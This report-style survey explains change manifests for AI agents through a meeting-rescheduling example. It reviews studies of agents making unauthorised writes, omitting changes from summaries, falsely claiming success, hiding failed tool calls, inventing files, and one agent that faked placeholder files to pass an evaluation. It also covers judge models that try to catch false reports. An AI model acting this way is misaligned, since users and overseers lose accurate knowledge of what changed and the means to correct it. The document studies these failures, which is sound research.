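# Manifests of side effects and changed state after AI agent tasks

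## What an agent changes, and the three records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating other software as well as writing text. It can search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet, pay for a booking or run a program, and some of these actions change the data stored in those systems. A change manifest is a structured list of the changes made during one task, with enough detail for a person to check each change and, where possible, reverse it.

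Such a list is needed because people often hand an agent a job, do something else, and come back to a message. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that software developers rarely follow each step of an agent's work, so this message often becomes the main account of what changed.

### Tools, reads and writes

An agent reaches other software through tools, which are functions that each have a name and a description of the inputs they accept. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, the model picks the tool and the moment to use it. One use of a tool is a tool call. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a set of test tasks on copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services, write a call as a function:

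*f*(*r*, *S*) = (*S′*, *O*)

The call takes a request *r*, such as "set the start of this event to Friday 10:00". The system state *S* is everything the system holds at that moment, such as the events in a calendar, the values in a spreadsheet or the list of people who may open a document. The call turns *S* into a new state *S′* and returns an output *O* to the agent. A write inserts, updates or deletes a record, so *S′* differs from *S*, while a read only gives the agent information and leaves the state unchanged.

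The agent observes *r* and *O* and has to infer the rest. A reply of "success" is weaker evidence of the new state than reading that state directly. *LedgerAgent* (2026), a method for agents that handle tasks such as refunds, orders and reservations, therefore requires a fresh read after every successful write.

An observer can't always tell from the outside whether a call reads or writes. A tool's developer can label it as read-only or destructive, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes all such labels as hints. A tool without labels is treated by default as one that may write, destroy something and reach outside systems. Some reads also leave small traces, as when opening an email marks it as read.

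### A meeting moved to Friday

Suppose a user tells an office agent, "Move Thursday's client review to Friday and book a bigger room." The agent moves the event, and the calendar notifies all twelve attendees, three of whom work outside the company. The agent books a room for 180 euros, and the user can cancel the booking until 18:00. It edits a budget cell that fourteen other cells depend on. It also changes the next-contact date in the client's record and gives the client edit access to the agenda. In its closing summary, the agent writes that the review is now on Friday at 10:00 in a larger room.

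The summary is accurate about the new time and the room, but it leaves out five changes: the notices to attendees, the 180-euro charge, the budget edit, the new contact date and the client's permission to edit the agenda. Each has a plausible reason. For example, the room costs money, so the budget should reflect it, and the client may want to add a point to the agenda. The user might approve of most of these changes, but she can't approve or object to them if she doesn't know about them, and after 18:00 she can no longer cancel the room.

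Every change in the example is a side effect in the programmer's sense, which covers any change that the agent's work makes outside its own conversation, even one the user asked for, such as moving the event. (Pysklo and colleagues use the term only for changes that the task does not explain.) The fourteen recalculated cells and the twelve notices are also downstream effects, which other systems produce in response to something the agent did. According to Google's *Events* reference for developers, the call that edits an event has a setting that notifies all guests, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody, so one word in a request can send all twelve notices. For people who edit events in the calendar itself, Google (2018) announced that guests without Google Calendar would always get an email about a change, whatever the organiser chose about notifications.

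The changes also differ in how fully they can be undone. *Cordon* (2026), a design that treats an agent's actions as transactions (groups of steps that a system can cancel together), separates local changes from effects that other people or systems can see. Software can restore a local change from a saved copy, but an effect visible outside must be held back beforehand or compensated for afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, similarly notes that payments, sent messages, deleted files and records in outside systems often have no literal undo, because the agent does not own them. The budget cell is easy to restore if somebody has the old value. Nobody can unsend the twelve notices, and the client may have used the edit access before the user withdraws it.

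### What counts as collateral

A collateral change is a side effect outside what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, turns this into a calculation, under the name "collateral damage". It takes the agent's successful writes, *W*, and records for each one the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed and whether the write reaches anyone outside the workspace. It then subtracts the set of authorised writes, *A*:

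collateral = *W* ∖ *A*

*A* holds what the user asked for. It also allows one bookkeeping change, which is marking an email as read when the agent also replied to it, filed it or otherwise dealt with it.

In the client review, *A* contains the move and the room, but not the budget edit, the contact date or the edit access. The notices are harder to classify. One of the benchmark's tasks is nearly the same as the example ("Move the Apr 22 review to 11am", with outside partners invited), and the benchmark counts unsolicited rescheduling invitations to the partners as unauthorised. Many organisers would disagree, since moving a meeting without telling the guests is worse than not moving it. The price of the room is also hard to classify, because "book a bigger room" permits some spending but the user never named a sum.

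The benchmark's designers concede that their boundary is a default that others can audit and that it won't be right everywhere. They had three outside annotators judge 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. The annotators reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, about a quarter of the total. This is a good reason for a manifest to list every side effect instead of only the collateral ones, since whoever builds the list can't determine in advance what the user would have allowed.

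In this report, a change manifest lists what an agent changed in someone's calendar, budget or files. *HarnessX* (2026) and *HarnessCompass* (2026), which both describe systems that improve agents automatically, use the same phrase for a record of edits to the agent's own prompts, tools and settings. Each entry in that record includes a prediction of which tasks the edit will fix, so that the system can test the prediction in the next round.

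### Three records of one task

When the agent stops, the user can in principle consult three records of its work. The closing summary is the message she has already read, the action log is the list of tool calls, and the state diff is the set of differences between what the systems held before and after the task. The three compare as follows for the client review, assuming that the diff covers the calendar, the room bookings, the budget, the client records and the document permissions.

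| Change | Closing summary | Action log | State diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event moved to Friday 10:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the old time |
| Room booked, 180 euros, cancellable until 18:00 | The room only | Yes, if the booking service returned the terms | The booking, and whatever terms it stores |
| Twelve notices, three to outsiders | No | At most the setting that triggered them | No |
| One budget cell edited | No | The new value | Old and new value |
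| Fourteen dependent cells recalculated | No | No | Yes |
| Next-contact date changed | No | The new date | Old and new date |
| Client given edit access to the agenda | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent writes the closing summary, which is short and in plain language. It can include the agent's reasons, which the other two records contain only if the agent wrote them into a call. Its weakness is that the model that did the work also chose what to mention.

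The software that runs the agent writes the action log, recording the request and output of each call as it runs. The agent writes its own report but not the log, so the log can be used to check the report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases its study of coding agents on this difference. In the sessions it studied, the agents' reports referred to only about one action in eleven.

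In the notation above, though, a log holds *r* and *O* but not *S* or *S′*. If a call changes something that neither the request nor the output mentions, the log misses the change, as it does with the fourteen budget cells. The log also lacks the old value of the edited cell, unless the agent happened to read the cell first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tests this gap with eleven tasks in which a routine command has hidden effects, such as deleting source files or overwriting configuration. On an ordinary filesystem, none of the agents reliably prevented the damage. In one run with better tools, an agent noticed that settings files had changed, opened them, and concluded that the edits looked like expected fixes.

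The log can also show a failed call for an action, such as a payment, that may have gone through. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran agents in simulated apps and made some writes return an error that did not reveal whether the write had succeeded. In 41.3% of the runs where agents mishandled such an error, the action took effect twice. If the room booking had returned such an error and the agent had tried again, the log would show one failure and one success, and the company might have two rooms.

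A separate program produces the state diff. It copies the contents of the systems before and after the task, matches the records by their identifiers, and lists which were added, removed or changed. The program needs no cooperation from the agent, and the diff includes the old values a person would need to make repairs.

However, a diff doesn't show who made a change. Agent-Diff avoids this problem by giving every run a fresh copy of the software in which only the agent acts, but in a working office a colleague may have edited the same budget in the same ten minutes. A diff also covers only the systems and tables that someone chose to copy. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas because the agent can't see them and the scoring doesn't need them. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but in the client review, omitting them would leave out the one change that twelve people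 have already noticed.

A diff also omits anything the agent did and then reversed, or tried and failed to do. If the agent had given the client access to the agenda and removed it a minute later, the two copies would match. Lia and Dipta flag a forbidden write even when the app refuses it, and some harmful actions even when the agent later reverses them, so their grader uses the final databases, the call log and the agent's messages together.

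### Done, authorised, reported

When people ask whether an agent's work succeeded, they tend to combine three questions: whether the agent did the task, whether the user authorised every change, and whether the summary reported every change. In the client review, the agent did the task, but the user did not authorise every change and the summary did not report them all.

The gap between completing a task and staying within permission is the best measured of these. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes a case in which the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about an outage-like fault in the company's software, while an internal ticket about the same fault is open. Four of the eleven models replied as asked but also added a comment to the ticket. A check on the outcome passes all four. Across the benchmark, agents reached the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful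 runs contained an unauthorised write. The 12.8% includes deliberately ambiguous tasks, for which the benchmark sets no goal, counts every run as a success, and treats any write before a clarifying question as a violation. On tasks with a clear instruction, the share was 4.1%.

That benchmark doesn't check what the agent wrote about its own work, so it can't measure reporting. Yang and colleagues point out that reporting varies independently of success, since an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately or a finished one wrongly. Disclosure is also independent of permission. If the agent had added "I also gave the client edit access to the agenda", its summary would have been more complete, but the access would still have been unauthorised. An agent that found no larger room on Friday, left the event where it was and reported this would have failed the task without making any collateral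 or unreported changes.

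## How much closing summaries report, and how often they are wrong

A closing summary can have three faults. An omission is something the agent did that the summary leaves out. A false claim is a statement that the agent's own records contradict or don't support. False success is the most serious kind of false claim, in which the agent says the task is complete although the state of the system shows that it is not. The summary in the client review contained only omissions. If it had also said that the client had confirmed the new time, with no reply from the client in the log, that would have been a false claim. If the event had still been on Thursday, the summary would have reported a false success.

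Researchers have measured all three, mostly in coding agents. Their percentages are easy to misread because one study divides by tool calls, another by reports, another by user complaints and another by failed tasks.

### What summaries leave out

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public corpus of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The developers chose to log and publish these sessions. The release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used contains 5,851 sessions from 205 code repositories, with 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

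They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report, used a language model to split that message into separate claims, and matched each claim to at most one call in the log. Omission is the share of calls that no claim matched:

Om(*L*, *R*) = 1 − |{*a* ∈ *L* : some claim in *R* matches *a*}| / |*L*|

Here *L* is the log, *R* is the report and |*L*| is the number of calls. Over 5,115 sessions the mean was 0.906 and the median 0.949.

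These numbers sound worse than they are, because each claim can match only one call. The median session had 59 calls and the median report had four claims, so omission in such a session can't fall below 0.93, however candid the agent is. A sentence such as "I updated the date format in nine files" covers one edit and leaves eight unmatched. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. I think their more useful finding is that omission hardly depended on how the session went. It was only about 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

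Their second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied. They scored the list by F1, which combines precision (how much of the list is right) with recall (how much of the log the list covers) and runs from 0 to 1. The mean over 5,289 sessions was 0.202. Length limits this score too, since a list of four correct actions against a log of 59 gets only 0.13.

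Both measures count reads as well as writes, so neither gives the rate of unreported side effects. An agent may open thirty files to find the one line it has to change, and nobody wants those thirty files listed in the summary. Suppose the agent in the client review made fifteen reads and five writes (the event, the room, the budget cell, the contact date and the edit access), and its summary mentioned only the first two writes. Omission would be 1 − 2/20, or 0.90, over all calls and 1 − 2/5, or 0.60, over the writes alone. Twenty more reads would raise the first figure to 0.95, even though no more writes would go unreported.

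*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) comes closer to a count of writes, since it covers only trials in which an agent had damaged a database. In 172 of 739 such trials (23.3%), the final report was missing, said that nothing had changed, or named none of the changed objects. In 123 of those 172, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had run out of turns. Of the 616 reports written, the automatic check flagged 49 (8.0%) as omitting or denying the change. On reading, 23 of those 49 turned out to be accurate, so at least 26 (4.2%) did omit or deny it.

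When an agent has done visible damage and gets as far as writing a report, it usually mentions something about the damage. But the test is lenient. A report passes if it names one changed object, even if the agent changed five, and nobody reread the reports that passed. The result is also a share of trials, while a true rate of unreported side effects would be a share of individual changes, including the harmless ones that make up most of an agent's work.

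Agents can also leave out effects they never intended. In module shadowing, a file in the working folder has the same name as a software library, so a program that tries to load the library runs the file instead. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compared agents' final reports with independent histories of the file system. Most trials in which the planted code ran ended without a report of the security problem. Thirteen reports did mention it, but in three of those the agent denied that the code had run, although the histories recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. Some agents had also deleted or overwritten the marker file the code left behind, so in those cases the final folder alone could not show whether the code had run.

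### Summaries that drift towards the plan

Coding agents often write down a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the final report resembles what the agent planned more than what it did. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute, and measured how much of the report each of the other two contains:

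*C*(*R*, *X*) = LCS(*R*, *X*) / |*R*|

drift = *C*(*R*, *P*) − *C*(*R*, *L*)

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. Say an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, skips the tests, and then reports an edit and a test run. The plan contains both reported steps and the log contains only one, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A negative value means the report is closer to the log than to the plan.

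Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was exactly zero, and drift was positive, meaning the report was closer to the plan than to the log, in 38.7% of them. Reports therefore did not generally lean towards the plan. But drift rose with the distance between plan and execution (a rank correlation of 0.55). The median report was closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, while reports were closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it. Such departures were common, as agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average.

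This matters for side effects because an agent that improvises is also likely to make unexpected changes, and its summary seems to be less reliable in those sessions. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the effect. The median report has four claims, so the index can take only a few values, and the sequences record the types of action but not which file or record the agent touched. A report can also follow the order of the plan and still be right about the result.

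### How often the claims are false

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but this part failed. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that simple text matching could not place. The researchers then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 56% of them, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model erred mostly by accepting too many claims. It accepted 67%, while the researchers accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims.

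In one hand-coded example, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. A third announced that it had created a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project), when it had only inspected an existing test run and read some files. The last two agents reported side effects that don't appear in their logs, and a developer might act on either report.

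In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of these episodes. Typically, the agent claimed that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the next few messages showed that it had not. The figure is a share of complaints, not of all sessions, and it covers only what developers noticed and raised in the chat. Developers will rarely object to an extra file edit that the agent doesn't mention, so this method misses nearly all omissions.

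Tang and colleagues found that complaints became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of complaints involving inaccurate self-reporting grew. A change in which tools people use may account for part of that growth. The share was higher for command-line agents (26.66%) than for those built into a code editor (20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common over the period. When Tang and colleagues tested the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

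Yang and colleagues took the cases that Tang's team had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven subtypes within four categories:

| Category | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when some controls on the page still had the old text boxes |
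| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Fourteen pending to-do items, when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A named audio function blamed for silence, when no check had isolated it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix "already on" a pull request that had closed an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

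In one case, an agent overstated its success after a user asked it to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request used a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. The user found out because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name before discovering that it had the wrong repository, and then delivered the work. Its first report omitted that the pull request had not been updated and that the agent had created a branch nobody asked for. A manifest entry giving the repository and branch of each push would have shown both.

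In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check, but on an older version of the code. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. A reviewer who checked only the service's health would have missed this.

Those 339 claims were selected because somebody had already caught them, so they can't show how common the problem is. To measure that, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each. One researcher compared the claims in 435 reports with the records of the preceding work, and another checked the verdicts. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

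The figure could well be too low, since claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the surviving records did not count as unfaithful. It also covers more than misreported changes, such as a wrong theory about why a program was silent. The percentages in the table can't separate misreported changes from other errors, because they describe the admitted claims, not the random sample.

Across the admitted cases, resolving a false claim after someone caught it took a mean of 4.29 further user messages (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57).

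These coding studies are not fully independent because their data overlap. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, and 5,785 of the sessions in the study by Tang and colleagues also came from it. All of the studies describe developers who volunteered to publish their logs.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead used set tasks in which agents running on twelve models reviewed collections of documents or code. They checked whether some text from every file had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. The agent ended 52.8% of those runs by explicitly claiming a complete review, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest.

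Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The false claims concerned files the agents had not read, so the study does not add to the count of hidden changes. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to elicit the behaviour reliably, so their percentages are probably high for everyday work.

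### False success and its denominators

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of completion with programmatic checks on the outcome. The larger of his two datasets holds 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. "Your refund has been processed" counts as false success, and "I'm unable to do that" counts as honest failure.

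He reports that false successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks and 3% in telecom. The last column below gives the same cases as a share of all runs, including the successful ones.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.5% |
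| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% |

If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, someone who reads "done" would be misled about 7% of the time (616 false claims out of 8,762). That is far less alarming than 45%, but still a concern for refunds. The share of failures falsely claimed as successes varied greatly by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

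The false-success labels are imprecise because a run fails if any part of the final state is wrong. An agent could truthfully report a refund, get another part of the request wrong, and still be labeled a false success. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether something worked, which Advani calls dual control. In the single-control airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change anything. Agents may make fewer false claims when the customer can see the result, but Advani offers this as a hypothesis because telecom is the benchmark's only dual-control domain and contributed just 15 false successes.

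Advani's second dataset comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, calendars, payments and shopping. Agents end by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, which made their status uninformative. He also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent never wrote a status. That left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit claim, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent claimed success. Because this rate covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how often a claim of "success" is correct. The models are also old: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder.

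### Whether another model can catch the errors

Advani tested whether a second model could catch false successes by reading the record of the agent's work. He tried five such judges on tau2-bench, each with five different prompts, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.64. Giving judges the exact specification of the task did not raise the best score.

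The judges went wrong because they treated confident language as evidence. Regardless of the outcome, three of them rated runs with assertive wording 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure. Removing the agent's final message raised the judges' best score from 0.58 to 0.64. In AppWorld, where there was no final message, the judges seem to have taken a long series of calls as a sign of completed work, and their best score was 0.54.

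If a company reviewed one run in ten, the best judge would find 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies would find 72%, though half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier learns the vocabulary of one domain, and its accuracy fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector. It gives a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the complete report, the record of the work that preceded it, and instructions based on their categories. The model picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with evidence. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it found 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model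 found 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06% with FaithDetector and 80.42% with the one-sentence request.

FaithDetector correctly flagged one claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only after a button click. One of its false alarms involved a standard installation command that normally creates a certain file. The command had succeeded, but the agent had not checked that the file existed.

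I think the two studies are compatible. Advani's judges were older models and had to give one verdict on a whole run. He checked their verdicts against the final state of a database, which a transcript may not reveal. Yang's annotators decided what was true from the same kind of records that FaithDetector reads, so the detector was more likely to agree with them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector and the annotations may share some errors.

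A claim checker such as FaithDetector also can't catch omissions, because it examines only what a report states, and better models won't change that. The closing summary in the client review would pass because everything it states is true. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about training, that a score rewarding only the absence of false claims favours leaving things out.

### How far this applies to office work

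Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat their study outside coding and considered two collections of recorded computer use. One stored actions and screen positions but nothing the agent had written, so there were no summaries to compare, and they did not get to the other in time. Among these studies, Advani's customer-service and personal-app runs are therefore the closest to the work of an agent that moves meetings and pays for rooms. They support the view that false success also occurs outside coding tools. They do not measure omissions, because neither dataset records whether an agent that correctly reported a finished task had also changed something it didn't mention.

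The figures from coding should not be applied to office tasks. Omission depends heavily on the length of the log, so an office task with eight calls would score much lower than a coding session with 59, even if its summary were just as selective. The 37.24% also includes claims about tests, builds and the causes of bugs, which have few equivalents in a task like rescheduling a meeting.

The habit of writing short summaries that stress the result probably carries over to office agents, and office users may find it harder to notice what is missing. A developer who doubts a summary can usually rerun the program or check in the version-control system which lines changed. In the client review, the user will see the new time as soon as she opens her calendar, but she has no reason to open the client's record or the agenda's sharing settings. A count based on complaints, like that of Tang and colleagues,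 could be lower for office agents simply because fewer people would find the errors.

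## Why summaries leave out or misstate changes

At least seven things can make a closing summary differ from what the agent changed, and several can affect the same task. The evidence for them is uneven. It counts as experimental here if someone varied the suspected cause and compared the results, observational if someone only recorded the fault as it happened, and conjectural if the explanation is plausible but untested.

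### Answering only what the user asked

One reason summaries leave out changes can be called selection. A user who asks an agent to move a meeting wants to know whether it moved, and two sentences can tell her. If the agent also updated the contact date in the client's record, that change is easy to leave out because it has little to do with her question.

The best evidence for selection comes from tasks that agents could not complete. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents such tasks, for example ones where the tool for opening a file was broken. Many of the instructions required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement, the share of answers that didn't mention the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.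 A narrow request can therefore lead an agent to leave out information that the user needs.

The evidence on incidental changes is only suggestive. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one record. In one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user in at most half of those runs, and they disclosed little when the action could be undone. Perhaps a reversible action seems too minor to mention, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

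The omitted facts are often relevant to the user. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), simulated supervisors read an agent's report and were then told either a fact it had omitted or one they already knew. The omitted fact changed their next instructions 18.9 percentage points more often than the known one. The study did not show that the changed instructions led to better results.

### Condensed memory

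A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds this limit, many agents use a process called compaction, in which a model writes a shorter version of the earlier history and the agent continues from that. A provisional result can appear as confirmed in the shortened history.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes such a case from 11 July 2026. A user had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a script that was supposed to query an online service and save the results in a file. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded and their results appeared in the terminal, but a time limit stopped the script before it could save them. The script ended with exit code 143, which shows that it had been told to terminate, yet the condensed history listed A1 and A2 as completed and included their values.

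A new session on a different model inherited this history and treated both results as confirmed. The user also treated them as confirmed in a separate chat. The user later opened the output file and found eleven failed queries and no successful ones.

A1 and A2 had both appeared on the screen, so the agent did not invent them. It mistook displayed output for saved output. It could make the same mistake in the client review if a booking page showed a room as provisionally held and the agent condensed its history before the booking was confirmed.

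This evidence is observational and rests mainly on one incident reported by one heavy user. The account doesn't explain how a script that stopped before saving its results left eleven failed queries in the file. It describes a procedure for reproducing the fault but reports no repeated trials.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, provide experimental evidence that condensing an agent's history loses important information. They took 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three runs, stopped each task partway, and had twelve models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. An agent then continued from each shortened version. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best model's versions.

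The researchers also examined the failed runs. In 56.7% of those that ended too early, something unresolved appeared as settled in the shortened history, compared with 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. When something critical was missing from the history, agents were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat work they had already done. The benchmark measures whether agents finish their tasks, not what they tell users, so the effect on closing summaries is still an inference.

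Agents may also continue after losing information they need. In one example from *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), an agent needed two earlier numbers, but only one was still in its context. It answered 3090 instead of 6392 and didn't mention that a number was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did say that an earlier number was missing, but continued with an invalid substitute.

### Accepted calls

A tool can accept a request and then carry it out late, in the wrong place or not at all. If the agent treats acceptance as proof that the change was made, it can report a change that hasn't happened. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks using tools such as calendars, notes and email, found missing, incomplete or misdirected writes in 95.4% of failed runs. That figure doesn't show what the agents told their users.

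*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested the cause by introducing faults into tools. In 6% to 26% of the affected runs, the agent ended by confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The error arose when the agent first received the faulty data and accepted it, before it had retried anything or lost track of its goal.

A related problem occurs when a tool accepts a query but the results never arrive. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) examines such a scenario from Huang and colleagues. The agent has the results of a narrow query but is still waiting for those of a broader one when the user asks a question that only the broader query can answer. None of the 200 reports GPT-5.5 wrote in this situation flagged the missing data.

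Requiring agents to check their work reduces these errors. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents using computer-aided design software produced 22 silent failures in 156 attempts without a required check, and five when they had to measure the result before claiming to be done. The share of completion claims that were correct rose from 64.1% to 96.0%.

A check made too early can also mislead, because some systems take time to show an update. An agent that mistakes the delay for a failure may repeat the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore allows three outcomes: the effect is present, it is absent, or the state is still inconclusive.

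### A login confirmed by logging out

Sometimes an agent changes the thing it is trying to confirm. One developer asked browser agents to log in to a practice website. A separate program counted the task as complete if the page showed a "Logout" link when the agent stopped.

In one run, an agent using Llama 3.3 70B typed a username and password and clicked "Login". It correctly noted that a "Logout" link had appeared, which meant the login had worked. Then it clicked the link and logged itself out. The "Login" link came back, and the agent reported that link as evidence of a successful login.

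The agent described its last click as though it were a check, but it may have failed to stop when the task was done. An agent using Mistral Small saw the same page, drew the same conclusion and stopped. The Llama agent made the mistake in 34 of 89 runs, and in none of 26 runs after the developer added three links above "Logout".

Adding links provided experimental evidence that the page's layout influenced the extra click, but the misreading of the page afterwards was only observed. All of this evidence comes from one developer, and the company hosting the Llama model withdrew the model before the developer could test a fix.

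### Running out of turns

An agent that reaches its turn limit may stop before it writes any summary. This happened in nearly all the database trials that had no report. The evidence is observational, but there is little doubt about the mechanism. Condensing can make the problem worse because it can lead the agent to repeat finished work, which uses up its remaining turns.

Reporting may also suffer before an agent reaches the limit. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested eight agent systems and found that withdrawing an agent's tools improved reporting by 0.3 to 18.7 percentage points, though the gain was at most one point for two of the systems. The results are consistent with the idea that writing a report competes with continuing the task. Software could reserve an agent's last turn for the report, but an error or a lost connection could still end the session first.

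### Training that rewards the appearance of completion

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. If the score depends on how complete the work looks, training can strengthen claims of completion as well as the work itself.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that, as training went on, increasingly claimed its answers met the grading criteria, even when the derivation or explanation the user had asked for was missing. The judge model could still give those answers high scores. This is direct evidence that false claims in written answers can become more common during training and earn a reward. It is conjecture that the same process makes agents misreport changes to files or calendars.

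*Tmax* (2026), which describes the training of command-line agents, reports a case in which an agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process after it had been trained with reinforcement learning. The agent then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected table by hand, reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". Someone who checked only the file names would not have noticed the deletion. The run scored zero, and the researchers found only two clear cases of such behaviour in a light check. The case shows an agent trying to satisfy the evaluation, but it doesn't show that training taught it to do so.

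### Hidden failures and the question of intent

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether agents hide failures. They wrote 200 tasks, in settings such as medicine, finance and law, that were impossible to complete as instructed. Eleven models attempted the tasks, and one of them, GPT-5, judged the answers. The instructions did not explicitly pressure the agents to lie. An answer counted as honest if it disclosed the problem, as did an invented file if anything in it hinted that it was synthetic.

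| What was wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Failure not mentioned | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacked the information | Gap not mentioned | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| File unreadable, with a similar file beside it | Other file used without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| Download tool missing | Failed download not mentioned | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
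| Download tool missing | Invented file saved | 22.3% | 5.0–42.5% |
| Document did not exist | Failed download not mentioned | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |
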